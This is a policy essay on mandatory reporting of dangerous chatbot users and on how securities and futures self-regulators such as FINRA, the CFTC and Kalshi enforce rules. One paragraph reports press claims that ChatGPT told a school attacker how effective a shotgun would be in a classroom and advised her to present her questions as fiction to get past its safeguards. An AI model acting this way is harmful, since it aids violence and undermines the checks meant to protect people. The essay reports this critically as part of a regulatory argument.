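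A hypothetical example shows how much the results depend on the threshold for referral. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and ten of them are planning an attack. The provider refers nine of the ten to the police, and wrongly refers one in every 100,000 of the other users. The police receive about 1,009 referrals, of which fewer than one in a hundred concerns a real attacker. At five hours each, checking them all takes about two and a half officers a year, which seems a small amount of police time for a chance to stop nine attacks. If the provider becomes more cautious and refers one in every 1,000 harmless users, the police receive about 100,000 referrals and need 250 officers. They catch the same nine people, but also visit about 100,000 harmless users because of something they typed.

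Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, opposes mandatory reporting. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* he accepts that, in hindsight, a report would have been better than a ban, but says we should judge the company on its process and whether it followed that process. He distinguishes rules about what a chatbot tells people from rules, such as a reporting duty, that make a company monitor what people tell the chatbot. He sees no obvious limit to such a duty, because email services and online document storage also hold private writing and the same logic would reach nearly everything people write. He would instead make companies publish their escalation standards and annual totals of disclosures to the police, with uniform rules introduced later if the standards turn out to be too strict.

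A duty to report can also chill speech. Some people who describe violence to a chatbot are writing fiction, and others have violent thoughts that they will never act on. If they expect a police visit, some will stop talking, including some whom the chatbot might have steered towards help. Others will move to a model that runs on their own computer, where no provider can see their conversations. The size of this effect is unknown.

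Geist's objections are much stronger against a low threshold than against a duty to report the few cases that a human reviewer finds alarming. His transparency rules would have exposed OpenAI's threshold before the shooting, which is a gain. They would not have exposed the June decision not to report, because annual totals count only the reports a company makes. Only someone with access to the file could have found that decision.

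In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, Taylor Owen and Helen Hayes urge Canada to regulate chatbots at once but warn that a reporting-first approach would neglect how companies design them. Later press reports gave their warning some support. In September 2026 the magazine *Mother Jones* reported that ChatGPT had described to the attacker how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom, and had advised her to present her questions as fiction to get past its safeguards. If that is accurate, OpenAI had a chance to intervene well before any question of calling the police arose.

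### Reports of child abuse material

US law already requires online companies to report one kind of misuse, child sexual abuse material. A provider that gains actual knowledge of such material on its service must report it as soon as reasonably possible to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes the report to the relevant police force in the United States or abroad. Van Dort gives the maximum fines as $850,000 for providers with at least 100 million monthly users and $600,000 for smaller ones, rising for repeat violations. The law does not require providers to search for the material.

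OpenAI sent 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, about 700 a day and more than eight times Anthropic's total. The difference probably has more to do with the number of users and what they upload than with each company's diligence, but the totals alone are not enough to confirm this.

This duty works fairly well because the material is illegal in itself. A reviewer can usually recognise it without guessing what the user intends, and software can match known images automatically. A violent message, by contrast, is usually legal, and its importance depends on who wrote it and why. Even so, the volume of reports about illegal material is a problem. NCMEC received 20.5 million reports from all companies in 2024. Researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found that year that police struggled to tell urgent reports from trivial ones, partly because many companies sent too little information,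 and vague reports about violence would be even harder to sort.

OpenAI's transparency page also lists 28 emergency government requests for user data in the same six months. It doesn't give the number of threats that the company itself referred to the police, which Geist and the Canadian bill both call for.

### Suspicious activity reports

A bank's duty is closer to what an AI provider would face, because banks have to judge behaviour. A US bank must identify each customer, watch the accounts, and file a suspicious activity report when it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves crime. It has 30 days from detection to file, or 60 if it has no suspect, and must telephone the authorities at once in urgent cases. It may not tell the customer about the report, and the law protects it from civil suits over its reports. The reports go to the Financial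 Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, which makes them available to investigators.

Supervisors examine a bank's whole compliance programme as well as its individual reports, so a bank can be penalised for failing to monitor transactions. TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 and paid about $3 billion in penalties after leaving about 92 percent of its transaction volume outside automated monitoring for six years. An American bank that handled Halden's takings would have had to report them, but the AI provider that banned the firm would have had no such duty.

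FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, but it is hard to establish how many of them helped anyone. The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, surveyed 19 institutions that reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 reports in 2017. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4 percent of reports led to follow-up from law enforcement. Banks want a lighter reporting burden, so they have a reason to publicise a low figure, and investigators can use a report without contacting the bank. Criminal investigators at the US tax agency, by contrast, say that in more than four in five of the cases they recommend for prosecution, the main suspect appears in a filing under the bank secrecy laws. That count includes routine reports of large cash transactions, of which banks file about 20 million a year, so it does not show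 that suspicious activity reports started those cases.

Előd Takáts modelled the standard economic explanation for over-filing in a 2011 paper on "crying wolf". A bank is fined if it fails to report a launderer but loses almost nothing by reporting an innocent customer. As fines rise, the bank reports transactions that are less and less suspicious, until it reports nearly everything and investigators learn little from the reports. He found US data consistent with the model and suggested lowering fines and charging banks a fee for each report. An AI provider that was penalised for failing to report and legally protected when it did would face the same incentives. Its mistaken reports would do more harm, because most bank reports sit in a database, while a report of planned violence can send an officer to someone's home.

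Over-filing has already weakened the audit trail in banking. In October 2025 FinCEN and the banking regulators told banks that they need not document a decision *not* to file, which saves them a lot of paperwork. An AI regulator that copied this guidance would no longer see cases like Halden's first alert.

### Knowing who the customer is

A report that names only an email address is of limited use to the police. Banks solve this with know-your-customer checks. They collect a name, date of birth, address and identification number before opening an account, and must understand the customer's business. Heim and colleagues proposed similar checks for companies that rent out computing power. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could assist cyberattacks.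 President Trump revoked the order behind the reporting requirement a year later, before the department had finalised the rule.

Some providers have introduced identity checks voluntarily. Since April 2025 OpenAI has asked organisations for a government-issued identity document before they can use some of its advanced models through the API, and each document can be used to verify only one organisation every 90 days. Anthropic's identity checks don't cover API customers, so Halden would have had to show a document to OpenAI but not to Anthropic.

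An identity check would not have exposed Halden, because its owner could have used his own passport. Asking what the business does, as a bank would, might have exposed it if someone had asked the "marketing agency" to name a client. In the Tumbler Ridge case, an identity check could have linked the second account to the banned one. To catch such cases reliably, though, a provider would have to check every user, which would attach a legal name to millions of private conversations. Canadians are already arguing about a milder requirement. MediaPolicy.ca expects the age limits in Bill C-34 to force anyone who looks close to 16 to provide photo identification or a face scan to use social media. Checking only accounts that a reviewer has already found worrying intrudes far less on privacy, and this is roughly what Anthropic does with personal accounts.

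### What a threshold has to settle

The existing rules differ on nearly every point that a reporting duty has to specify.

| Rule | Harm | Certainty | Imminence | Deadline | Recipient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, June 2025 | Serious physical harm to others | Credible risk | Required | Company's choice | Police |
| OpenAI, from February 2026 at the latest | Violence | Credible risk, even if the user names no target, means or time | Potential risk of imminent violence | Company's choice | Police |
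| Canada's Bill C-34 (guidelines) | Death or serious bodily harm | Reasonable grounds to suspect a risk | Not mentioned | Left to the guidelines | RCMP |
| US child abuse reports | Child sexual abuse material | Actual knowledge | Irrelevant | As soon as reasonably possible | NCMEC |
| US bank reports | Suspected crime, usually $5,000 or more | Reason to suspect | Not required | 30 days, or 60 without a suspect | FinCEN |

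The **severity** threshold should be high for any report that may send police to someone's home, and death or serious bodily harm is a sensible minimum. Fraud such as Halden's could go in a slower, written report to a financial-crime unit, which would also let the banks warn their customers.

A trained person should judge whether a threat is credible by reading the whole account, and a classifier score alone should never be enough. The rule could list signs of credibility, such as returning repeatedly to the same plan, having access to weapons, or having been banned before for violent content. It should also specify when a provider must reopen old files, because OpenAI's loosened criteria had no effect on an account it had already closed.

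The requirement that a threat be imminent was the problem in June 2025. A user who is eight months from an attack may not have chosen a date, and a provider that waits for one may report too late. It would be better to drop imminence as a condition for reporting and use it to decide how quickly the provider must report.

The deadline could be an hour or so for an attack that seems about to happen and a few days for a credible threat without a date, counted from when a reviewer confirms the concern. The 30 days that banks get to report suspicious activity would be far too long.

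**The recipient** has to be able to act on the report. A reviewer in San Francisco cannot be expected to know which police detachment covers a small town in British Columbia, so each country needs one desk that answers at any hour and can find the local force. Van Dort's expert tipline would suit doubtful cases, and CIPPIC, a Canadian internet-policy clinic, describes talks between the federal government and OpenAI about a similar role for Canadian experts. Urgent cases should go straight to the police because an expert panel may meet too late to help.

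## How securities and futures regulators delegate enforcement

A duty to report covers only the cases that a provider passes to the authorities, so the provider would still investigate and penalize most misuse alone. US securities and futures regulators have supervised private bodies that do this kind of work since the 1930s. The futures system is the closer match for AI, but it is easier to understand after the securities system, which set the pattern.

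### How the SEC controls exchanges and FINRA

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires stock exchanges to register with the SEC. To register, an exchange has to show that it can enforce the Act and its own rules against its members. In its early years the SEC mostly left this enforcement to the exchanges. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quotes William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, who said that government "would keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door" and hope never to use it.

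In 1938 Congress passed the Maloney Act, which extended the arrangement to dealers who traded with each other outside the exchanges. Their association, the NASD, later became FINRA. In 1975 Congress responded to gaps in private enforcement by giving the SEC much more control. An SRO must now submit its rule changes to the SEC and notify it of final disciplinary sanctions, which the SEC can review. SEC examiners can inspect the SRO's files. If the SRO doesn't enforce its rules, the SEC can censure it, limit what it does or withdraw its registration. The SEC can also bring its own case against a broker whom the SRO let off.

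The Cato Institute calls this drift "federalization" and expects the same to happen to a FINRA for AI, since a private body with more power attracts more public supervision. Some of that supervision is light. The SEC generally has up to 240 days to decide on a proposed rule (FINRA, 2026), but many changes take effect as soon as FINRA files them. The SEC's *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking* page lists ten changes from 15 October to 23 November 2026. Six took effect immediately, and most of those were technical adjustments for overnight trading. Of the other four, the SEC approved two after public comment, opened formal proceedings on one and invited comments on one. An AI regulator could sort changes to usage policies in the same way, letting routine edits take effect at once and consulting the public before a provider banned a whole category of use.

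### One FINRA case, step by step

Suppose a broker borrows money from a customer without telling his firm. The loan may not be a crime, but FINRA restricts such borrowing. The firm fires him over it and reports the reason to FINRA. Most FINRA cases against individuals begin with a report like this and do not involve fraud, according to Global Relay's *FINRA modernizes oversight*. Others begin with a routine examination of a firm, a surveillance alert or one of the 10,000 or more complaints that FINRA receives from investors each year.

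FINRA can demand a broker's bank statements and an interview, and can bar him from the industry just for ignoring the request. It cannot subpoena his customers, because its authority covers only its member firms and the people who work for them.

The investigators may close the matter, with or without a cautionary letter, or send it to FINRA's enforcement lawyers. Most cases that reach the lawyers end in a settlement, in which the broker accepts a sanction and gives up the right to a hearing. FINRA reduces sanctions for firms that report their own failures and fix them. According to Global Relay, the broker Ally Invest failed to preserve about 22.6 million business messages between 2016 and 2022 and left another 521,000 unreviewed. It paid $850,000 after FINRA credited it with "extraordinary cooperation".

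If the Ohio broker refuses to settle, FINRA files a complaint and a panel hears the case. The panel normally consists of a hearing officer, who is a lawyer on FINRA's staff, and two people with industry experience. The loser has 25 days to appeal to the National Adjudicatory Council, FINRA's internal appeals body, which can raise or lower the sanction. The broker then has 30 days to appeal to the SEC, which looks at the evidence afresh and can reduce or cancel the sanction but cannot increase it. His last ordinary step is to petition a federal court of appeals within 60 days. A fine or suspension normally does not take effect while the SEC considers the appeal, but a bar does. *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* concerned the related question of whether FINRA may expel a firm before any SEC review.

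Halden's owner, by contrast, could appeal only once, to another employee of the company that banned him. The SEC audits FINRA's overall work and also decides individual appeals, while the AI regulator in the Halden example only audits.

An AI regulator modelled on FINRA might have to leave out most individual appeals. FINRA oversees more than 3,200 firms and 630,000 registered people, according to *Advancing FINRA’s Mission With AI* by its chief executive, Robert Cook. It brought roughly 550 disciplinary actions in 2024, fewer than one for every thousand of those people. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026. A system that gives each contested case a hearing officer and two panellists could not handle that many, so an AI version would have to keep full hearings for a small minority, such as businesses that lose a service they depend on.

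FINRA also delegates some investigations to firms. Firms must report certain serious compliance failures within 30 days of identifying them. Global Relay reports that, under a pilot programme, some of these firms can investigate the failure and tell FINRA what they found, whereas FINRA might previously have demanded documents straight away. At the same time, FINRA hired two outside experts to review its own enforcement programme because, one official said, people shouldn't check their own work.

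### How futures exchanges police their traders

A futures contract commits two parties to trade something, such as oil or wheat, at a fixed price on a later date. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates the exchanges where people trade these contracts. Under the Commodity Exchange Act, a registered exchange must have "the capacity to detect, investigate, and apply appropriate sanctions" to anyone who breaks its rules. A law on delegated enforcement against AI misuse could start from this requirement, replacing "exchange" with "provider" and "rules" with "usage policy".

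The CBOE Futures Exchange, a well-documented example, runs a market in contracts on stock-market volatility. Its rulebook covers anyone who places a trade, directly or through a broker, and anyone for whose benefit the trade is made. An AI provider could write equivalent terms for people who use its model through someone else's app, but it would need the app's owner to identify them.

In the mid-2010s the exchange paid the National Futures Association (NFA), an SRO for the futures industry, to watch its market. NFA software flagged suspicious trades for an analyst to review on the next trading day. If the records suggested a violation, the NFA opened an investigation and contacted the traders. When it found nothing wrong, it wrote a closure memo, which NFA managers and the exchange's chief regulatory officer signed. When it found a possible violation, it sent a summary to the exchange, whose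 own investigators recommended whether to take disciplinary action. If Halden's provider had required a signed memo, a second person would have reviewed the decision of 9 March before it became final.

The CFTC audits this work through rule enforcement reviews. According to the CFTC's *Designated Contract Markets (DCMs)* page, a review normally covers the twelve months before it starts. Staff study the exchange's documents and systems, interview its officials and write a detailed report. Some reviews cover market surveillance, others discipline or record-keeping, and staff can also compare several exchanges on one duty. As of April 2025, the page listed more than 50 published reports from 1998 to 2017, nearly three a year, and none after that. The CFTC may have carried out later reviews without publishing them, but the public can no longer see how well the exchanges did.

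### The 2016 review of the CBOE Futures Exchange

The CFTC's *Trade Practice Rule Enforcement Review of the CBOE Futures Exchange, LLC* (2016) covered March 2014 to February 2015. The exchange closed only four relevant investigations in that period, so the reviewers read all four files and a sample of cases closed later. They also read board minutes, staffing charts and the exchange's contract with the NFA, and interviewed staff at the exchange and the NFA. Both organisations could comment on a draft before publication.

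The CFTC distinguishes between a deficiency, which breaches a regulation and which the exchange must correct, and a recommendation, which is advice. It found three deficiencies and made six recommendations. These were the main ones:

| Subject | What the CFTC found | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of investigations | The four cases took 211, 591, 807 and 987 days, against a normal limit of one year | Deficiency |
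| Staffing | Seven investigators left during the review year and the following year | Deficiency |
| Supervision of the NFA | Poor communication about open cases probably added to the delays | Deficiency |
| Decisions not to discipline | In two cases traders placed test orders in the live market and received only a warning letter | Recommendation |
| Disagreements with the NFA | In three investigations the exchange dropped a possible violation without documenting it for the NFA | Recommendation |
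| Investigation manual | It did not properly explain how staff should review referrals or write reports | Recommendation |

Apart from the delays, the CFTC was fairly complimentary. It found the investigative work "thorough and complete" and the surveillance tools adequate.

The reviewers interviewed people and asked about staffing, so they learned about more than individual cases. The chief regulatory officer had complained about the number of investigators leaving. The human resources department told her that a 2012 study had found the exchange's salaries competitive, but never gave her the study. An auditor who read only case files would have seen that investigations were slow without learning why. Similarly, in the Halden case, the log of 9 March would show a two-minute decision but not the manager's target behind it.

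The exchange had also hired an outside firm to test the NFA's surveillance system with made-up trades. Six of the twelve types of alert tested did not go off. The exchange and the NFA concluded that the main fault lay in the test trades, which didn't match the way the software worked. That may be right, but the explanation came from the two organisations whose system was being tested. Planting test cases is still one of the few ways to learn about misuse that nobody detected, and a provider could test its fraud filter this way quite cheaply.

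The CFTC says its method is not designed to uncover every failure. The case files it lists are for investigations, so such a review would probably have missed Halden's first alert, which an analyst dismissed without opening an investigation. The report also came out almost sixteen months after the review year ended, and by then an AI provider might have replaced both its models and its filters. The reviewers could read every file because there were only four. Auditing a provider that bans tens of thousands of accounts a day would require a sampling method that the CFTC has never had to develop.

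The CFTC (2017) later reviewed the disciplinary programmes of four exchanges owned by CME Group, the largest US futures company. It found that the staff were experienced and the programmes generally adequate, and it made three recommendations about documentation and one about warning letters.

### Insider trading on Kalshi

The futures model has had a more public test in prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Trading on platforms registered with the CFTC exceeded $25 billion in 2025, according to the agency's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026). Kalshi, one of the largest platforms, is a registered futures exchange, so it must police its own traders. The obvious danger is that people will bet on outcomes they already know or can change.

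In February 2026 Kalshi published two cases. In the first, a candidate for governor of California had bet about $200 on his own candidacy and posted a video about it. Kalshi's staff saw the video in May 2025 and contacted him the same day, according to Mondo Visione's *CFTC Enforcement Division Issues Prediction Markets Advisory* (2026). He received a five-year ban and a penalty of ten times his stake. In the second, a video editor had bet about $4,000 on what would happen in his employer's YouTube videos. His near-perfect record of betting on unlikely outcomes triggered an alert, and he received a two-year suspension and a penalty of five times his stake.

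Other users had also sent in tips about the editor, because Kalshi publishes its trading data. An AI provider would get far fewer such tips, since normally only the provider and the customer see a conversation with a chatbot.

The CFTC responded with an advisory saying that both men may have broken federal rules, but it left the punishment to Kalshi. CFTC chairman Michael Selig called exchanges the agency's "first line of defense". Samuel, Leonard and colleagues (2026) call this policy "exchange-first" in *Insider Trading In Prediction Markets*. They explain that an exchange that tolerates insiders loses business, because traders leave when they suspect they are betting against insiders. An AI provider has a weaker incentive to police its users, since the victims of a fraud like Halden's are usually not its customers.

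Kalshi's enforcement figures have risen quickly. When it published the two cases, Kalshi said it had opened 200 investigations in the previous year, of which more than a dozen had become active cases. In the first quarter of 2026 alone, it opened more than 150, blocked over 100 suspected insider trades and referred at least 20 cases to law enforcement, according to The Defiant's *Kalshi Reports 150+ Insider-Trading Investigations in Q1*. These are the company's own figures, published while it was advertising its ban on insider trading and, according to *Kalshi cracks down on insider trading* (Hong, 2026), trying to prove that it polices the problem. A rise in investigations could reflect more effort, more insiders or more traders. Kalshi has set up a committee, which it calls independent, to publish quarterly statistics. As of April 2025, the CFTC's list of rule enforcement reviews included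 none of Kalshi.

Federal authorities have taken part in the larger cases. In April 2026 the CFTC and the Justice Department brought their first insider-trading charges over prediction markets, accusing a soldier who took part in the operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, of making more than $400,000 from bets about it on the platform Polymarket. The Justice Department acknowledged Polymarket's help. In July Kalshi said it was working with the CFTC on trades by a White House teleprompter operator, who appeared to have made about $90,000 betting on the president's speeches, according to Law360's *Kalshi Says Gov't Employee Traded On Trump Speeches*. He later had to pay $172,000, CBS News' *Ex-White House teleprompter operator ordered to pay $172,000 for insider bets* reported.

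The exchange Kalshi and its regulator, the CFTC, both punished former congressman George Santos for the same trades, so their penalties can be compared directly. In February 2026 he bet on whether he would attend the president's State of the Union address while making public statements about his plans, some of them false or misleading. The contract prices moved, and he made $17,839.57, according to Kalshi's *Notice of Settlement of Disciplinary Action* (2026). The CFTC ordered him to pay $35,000, Law360's *CFTC Fines George Santos Over Prediction Market Trades* reported, and banned him from trading for three years. Dawson (2026), in *CFTC issues fine and trading ban to former Congressman George Santos*, reported both penalties on 3 August, more than three weeks before Kalshi's sanction took effect on 28 August. Kalshi banned him permanently and imposed a penalty of $71,356, about four times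 his profit. Kalshi's sanction was harsher, but its ban applies only to its own exchange.

The CFTC has since taken steps to rely less on what the exchanges tell it. In June 2026 it proposed to consider an exchange's ability to police a contract when deciding whether certain contracts are against the public interest. In November it approved a rule that changes, from 29 January 2027, how the platforms report trading data and also requires them to collect data on traders' identities (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). Samuel and colleagues point out that a regulator with data from several exchanges can spot a scheme that each exchange sees only in part. An AI regulator that received only individual providers' enforcement records could not do this.

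It is less clear whether the CFTC has enough people to use the data. Bloomberg Government's *CFTC's Ex-Leaders Doubt It Can Juggle Crypto, Prediction Markets* reports that the administration asked for $410 million and set a staffing target of about 650 for the 2027 fiscal year. In a July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), a senator asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the CFTC's staff cuts. The agency's small size gives it a good reason to delegate enforcement, but it also leaves fewer people to check the exchanges, and cancelled audits attract much less attention than cancelled prosecutions.

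### Which advantages have evidence behind them

SROs bring in money that a legislature would otherwise have to provide. FINRA spends over a billion dollars a year, more than twice the CFTC's requested budget, and most of its money comes from the industry it regulates. A public regulator can also raise money from industry, as the SEC does by charging fees on securities trades to offset its budget. The more important difference between FINRA and the SEC is that Congress does not set FINRA's budget each year.

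This money pays for large-scale surveillance. FINRA monitors trading across markets for 26 SROs that run 35 exchanges, and Cook says its software reviews hundreds of billions of market events a day. These figures are good evidence of coverage, but they don't show what share of the manipulation FINRA catches, which FINRA probably doesn't know. Its reach also has limits, since it recently began examining some lower-risk firms every six years instead of every four, with a promise to monitor them in between.

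As evidence of expertise, FINRA points out that its regulatory staff now have to pass the same qualification exams as the industry. Exams measure knowledge, but the CFTC's favourable judgement of the CBOE exchange's investigations is better evidence because the CFTC is an outside body and had read the files. Samuel and colleagues report that the New York and American stock exchanges built sophisticated surveillance systems decades before regulators formally required them. This supports the idea that an exchange will invest in policing when its own business depends on it.

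A private enforcer can freeze an account within hours, as Kalshi did with the candidate, and it needs no court order. Finishing a case can take much longer. Kalshi published the candidate's case nine months after the freeze, and the CBOE exchange's investigations took an average of 649 days. The public regulator can also be faster, as when the CFTC punished Santos several weeks before Kalshi did. AI providers already ban people quickly, but these examples give little reason to expect that a proper investigation and appeal would be quick as well.

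The clearest advantage is that private bodies can punish conduct that is wrong but legal, or that no prosecutor would bother with. FINRA requires "high standards of commercial honor", so it can discipline the Ohio broker for his loan without proving fraud. Federal commodities law generally lets people trade on private information unless they obtained or used it deceptively, in breach of a duty. *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) concludes that some platforms prohibit more than the government may be able to pursue. Kalshi, for example, prohibits trading on any event that the trader can influence, whether or not he deceives anyone. A federal case over a $200 bet would have cost far more than it was worth, but Kalshi could deal with the bet under its own rules.

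Broad rules also give the enforcer a lot of discretion. Kalshi's notice cites six rules against Santos for what was essentially one scheme. An AI usage policy is at least as broad, and unlike Kalshi, an AI provider doesn't have to submit its rules to a regulator.

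## Where self-policing in securities markets failed

Private bodies that police US securities markets have sometimes let serious misconduct continue for years. In the best-documented cases, they already had evidence that something was wrong but acted only after professors, journalists, the SEC or the collapse of a fraud exposed it.

### Nasdaq's missing eighths

In the early 1990s the NASD, FINRA's predecessor, owned and policed the Nasdaq stock market. Nasdaq relied on market makers, dealers who quote a bid, the price at which they will buy a share, and a higher ask, the price at which they will sell it. The gap between the best bid and the best ask, called the inside spread, is a cost to investors. Most prices moved in eighths of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. If the best bid was $20 and the best ask was $20.25, someone who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them lost $250. If one dealer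 had raised the bid to $20.125, the loss would have been $125.

In a 1994 paper, finance professors William Christie and Paul Schultz showed that for 70 of the 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks they studied, including Apple, dealers almost never quoted odd eighths (1/8, 3/8, 5/8 or 7/8). If nobody quotes an odd eighth, the inside spread cannot fall below 25 cents. Trading volume and the other usual influences on spreads did not explain the pattern, so they asked whether the dealers were tacitly colluding. Newspapers reported the findings in late May. On 27 May dealers in Microsoft, Cisco and Amgen began to use odd eighths, and the average spread on those stocks fell by nearly half, as Christie and Schultz reported in a follow-up paper with Jeffrey Harris.

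The SEC (1996) later confirmed the pattern with data on the whole market. The dealers had an unwritten rule that anyone whose bid and ask were 75 cents or more apart should quote only in quarters. They followed it in more than 80 percent of the US stocks on Nasdaq's main list, over 3,200 of them. Dealers who broke the rule got hostile phone calls, and some rivals refused to trade with them. One trader testified that he had called a competitor to get his spreads "to conform to what I thought was the right thing to do". On Instinet, a private trading network whose prices the public did not see, the same dealers used odd and even eighths almost equally for the same stocks. The Justice Department found no evidence of an express agreement among all the dealers, but the convention still harmed investors.

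The NASD had known about the convention for years. In June 1990 its Trading Committee, which consisted largely of market makers, discussed it in front of the association's lawyers and surveillance staff. One member called it an "ethic", and two others explained that anyone who narrowed a spread would get phone calls. The committee decided to leave the matter to a traders' trade association. In June 1992 a senior executive sent the NASD's top managers a memo describing the missing odd eighths and the pressure on dealers who narrowed spreads. He recommended protecting those dealers from harassment, but the managers did not investigate. When *Forbes* described the phone calls in August 1993, the same executive wrote to his colleagues that he believed the account.

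After the professors published, the NASD publicly denied the problem and set out to discredit the study with its own research. Its contract with one outside economist let it pay $1,000 to block publication, because poor results might bring bad publicity.

The NASD failed to act partly because it saw wide spreads as a commercial problem. The New York Stock Exchange was using them to lure companies away from Nasdaq, so the NASD urged its dealers to narrow their quotes when it should have investigated their conduct. The dealers also had great influence over the NASD through its board and committees.

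The NASD put a lot of effort into cases against firms that the dealers disliked. Its Small Order Execution System (SOES) automatically filled small orders at the dealers' quoted prices, and some firms used it to trade rapidly against dealers who were slow to update their quotes. The NASD set up a telephone line for reporting SOES violations, ran special "sweep" examinations, and its New York office delayed membership applications from firms that seemed likely to use the system heavily. Some of these firms may well have broken the rules, but the NASD treated complaints against dealers differently. When a dealer refused to trade at his own quoted price, the victim had to file a written complaint, which could take months to resolve. SOES firms filed several thousand of these complaints, and an NASD committee excluded most of them using criteria that contradicted the NASD's own rule.

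The SEC counted the NASD's formal cases against firms that also belonged to the New York Stock Exchange, a group that included the industry's larger firms.

| Year | Refusing to trade at quoted prices | Late or inaccurate trade reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1991 | 2 | 9 |
| 1992 | 2 | 6 |
| 1993 | 0 | 4 |
| 1994 | 2 | 3 |
| 1995 | 13 | 16 |

The SEC opened its formal inquiry in the autumn of 1994, which explains the jump in 1995. Late reporting had been common before then. Between February and December 1994, dealers reported at least 3.6 percent of Nasdaq trades late, about forty times the rate on the New York Stock Exchange.

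An official who looked only at the NASD's total number of cases would have seen an active enforcement programme. To find the problem, the official would have had to check which firms the cases were against. An AI provider could produce the same pattern if it banned thousands of small accounts every day while its analysts cleared alerts about a few large customers. Nobody could detect this from the totals Anthropic publishes.

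Christie and Schultz could expose the dealers because outsiders could obtain Nasdaq's price quotes. Class-action lawyers, the *Los Angeles Times*, the Justice Department and the SEC then followed up, and SEC staff reviewed thousands of hours of recorded telephone calls. Outsiders have no comparable data on how an AI provider treats its customers, so an auditor with access to the files would have to find suspicious patterns as well as investigate them.

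On 8 August 1996 the SEC censured the NASD (SEC 1996). It imposed no fine because the NASD had committed an extra $100 million over about five years to surveillance and staff. The NASD settled without admitting or denying the main findings and accepted 14 undertakings.

The first undertaking required public and other non-industry members to fill at least half the seats on the NASD's board, on the boards of its regulatory subsidiaries and on six important committees. Five more concerned the independence and fairness of regulation. A new subsidiary, NASD Regulation, would police the members day to day with full access to Nasdaq's records. Its staff alone would decide whom to investigate and prosecute, and lawyers employed as hearing officers would preside over disciplinary cases. The NASD would apply uniform standards to all applicants, and its internal auditors would report to a committee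 with a non-industry majority.

Seven undertakings dealt with trading itself. Within two years the NASD had to build an audit trail that followed each order from the customer's first contact to the final trade. It had to improve its checks on order handling and trade reports, and resolve complaints about unhonoured quotes during the same trading day. It also had to propose a ban on coordinating quotes or retaliating against competitors, discipline dealers who did either, and change or repeal a rule that discouraged dealers from narrowing their quotes. The last undertaking required an independent consultant to report on progress for three years.

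The NASD (1996) replied that it had already become "a very different, and stronger, organization", and it had created the new subsidiary before the settlement. But in the last report, the consultant still criticised the NASD for having too few public members. It was counting board members of brokerage firms as public representatives, although the SEC had told it in 1997 that they belonged to the industry. The dealers paid about $1 billion to settle the investors' class action.

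### The New York specialists

On the New York Stock Exchange, one firm, called the specialist, ran the trading in each stock. It matched buyers with sellers and was supposed to trade for itself only when the market needed it. If one customer wanted to sell at the market price and another wanted to buy, the specialist should have let them trade with each other, perhaps at $30.03. Some specialists instead bought from the seller at $30.00, sold to the buyer at $30.05 and kept the difference. Others traded ahead, filling their own orders before a customer's.

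In April 2005 the SEC settled with the New York Stock Exchange over its failure to police improper trading, which the SEC found had cost customers more than $158 million from 1999 to 2003. The exchange should have been able to find the trades without a tip, since they took place on its own floor and went through its own systems. The SEC had acted against it in 1999 for failing to police brokers on the same floor, so the exchange had reason to check how well its surveillance worked.

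The exchange's leaders had little incentive to look for violations. The chairman, Richard Grasso, was responsible for both the exchange's business and its regulation, and executives of firms that the exchange regulated sat on the board that set his pay. He resigned in September 2003 after an outcry over his $139.5 million payout. Nobody has shown that his pay caused the weak policing, but he was badly placed to confront firms whose executives had helped set it.

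The exchange began to investigate its specialists in 2003, while the SEC investigated both the specialists and the exchange. The seven specialist firms paid about $247 million in 2004. After Grasso left, the exchange appointed a board independent of the industry and a chief regulatory officer who reported to the directors rather than the chief executive. The 2005 settlement added $20 million for an outside auditor to review the exchange's regulation every two years until 2011. It also added a trial of video and audio surveillance on the floor.

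Investors also sued the exchange, but a federal appeals court held in 2007 that it was immune from claims over its work as a regulator. If legislators gave AI providers the same immunity, a wrongly banned customer or the victim of a fraud the provider missed would have to rely entirely on the public regulator.

### Madoff and Stanford

FINRA investigated its own performance after two frauds collapsed within ten weeks of each other. Bernard Madoff's investment business had sent clients statements for about $65 billion that did not exist. It ended in December 2008, when he ran out of cash and confessed to his sons, who reported him. In February 2009 the SEC charged Allen Stanford, who had used his own US brokerage firm to sell about $7 billion of certificates of deposit, a savings product, from his bank in Antigua. A committee of FINRA's board, led by Charles Bowsher, a former head of the Government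 Accountability Office (GAO), published its findings in October 2009.

The committee's findings on Stanford were more damaging. Between 2003 and 2005 the NASD received credible warnings from at least five sources, including the SEC's Fort Worth office, that the certificates might be fraudulent. NASD staff hesitated because they thought certificates from a foreign bank might not count as securities, which would have put them outside the NASD's authority. But in 2007 the NASD fined Stanford's brokerage $10,000 over misleading sales literature for the same certificates. It was therefore able to regulate how the firm described the certificates, but it had not established whether any real investment backed them.

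FINRA and the NASD had regularly examined Madoff's brokerage, but his fraud was in the investment advisory business, which he ran from the same firm and which neither body had authority to regulate. The committee still found that examiners had come across facts they should have pursued. FINRA responded by setting up a fraud detection office and a channel for whistleblowers.

In both cases examiners kept to their remit and did not make sure that someone else was examining the rest. The same could happen with AI when a developer and a cloud company each hold part of the evidence about a customer. A rule requiring enforcers to pass on suspicions outside their remit would add little work, but in Stanford's case someone would also have had to act on those suspicions.

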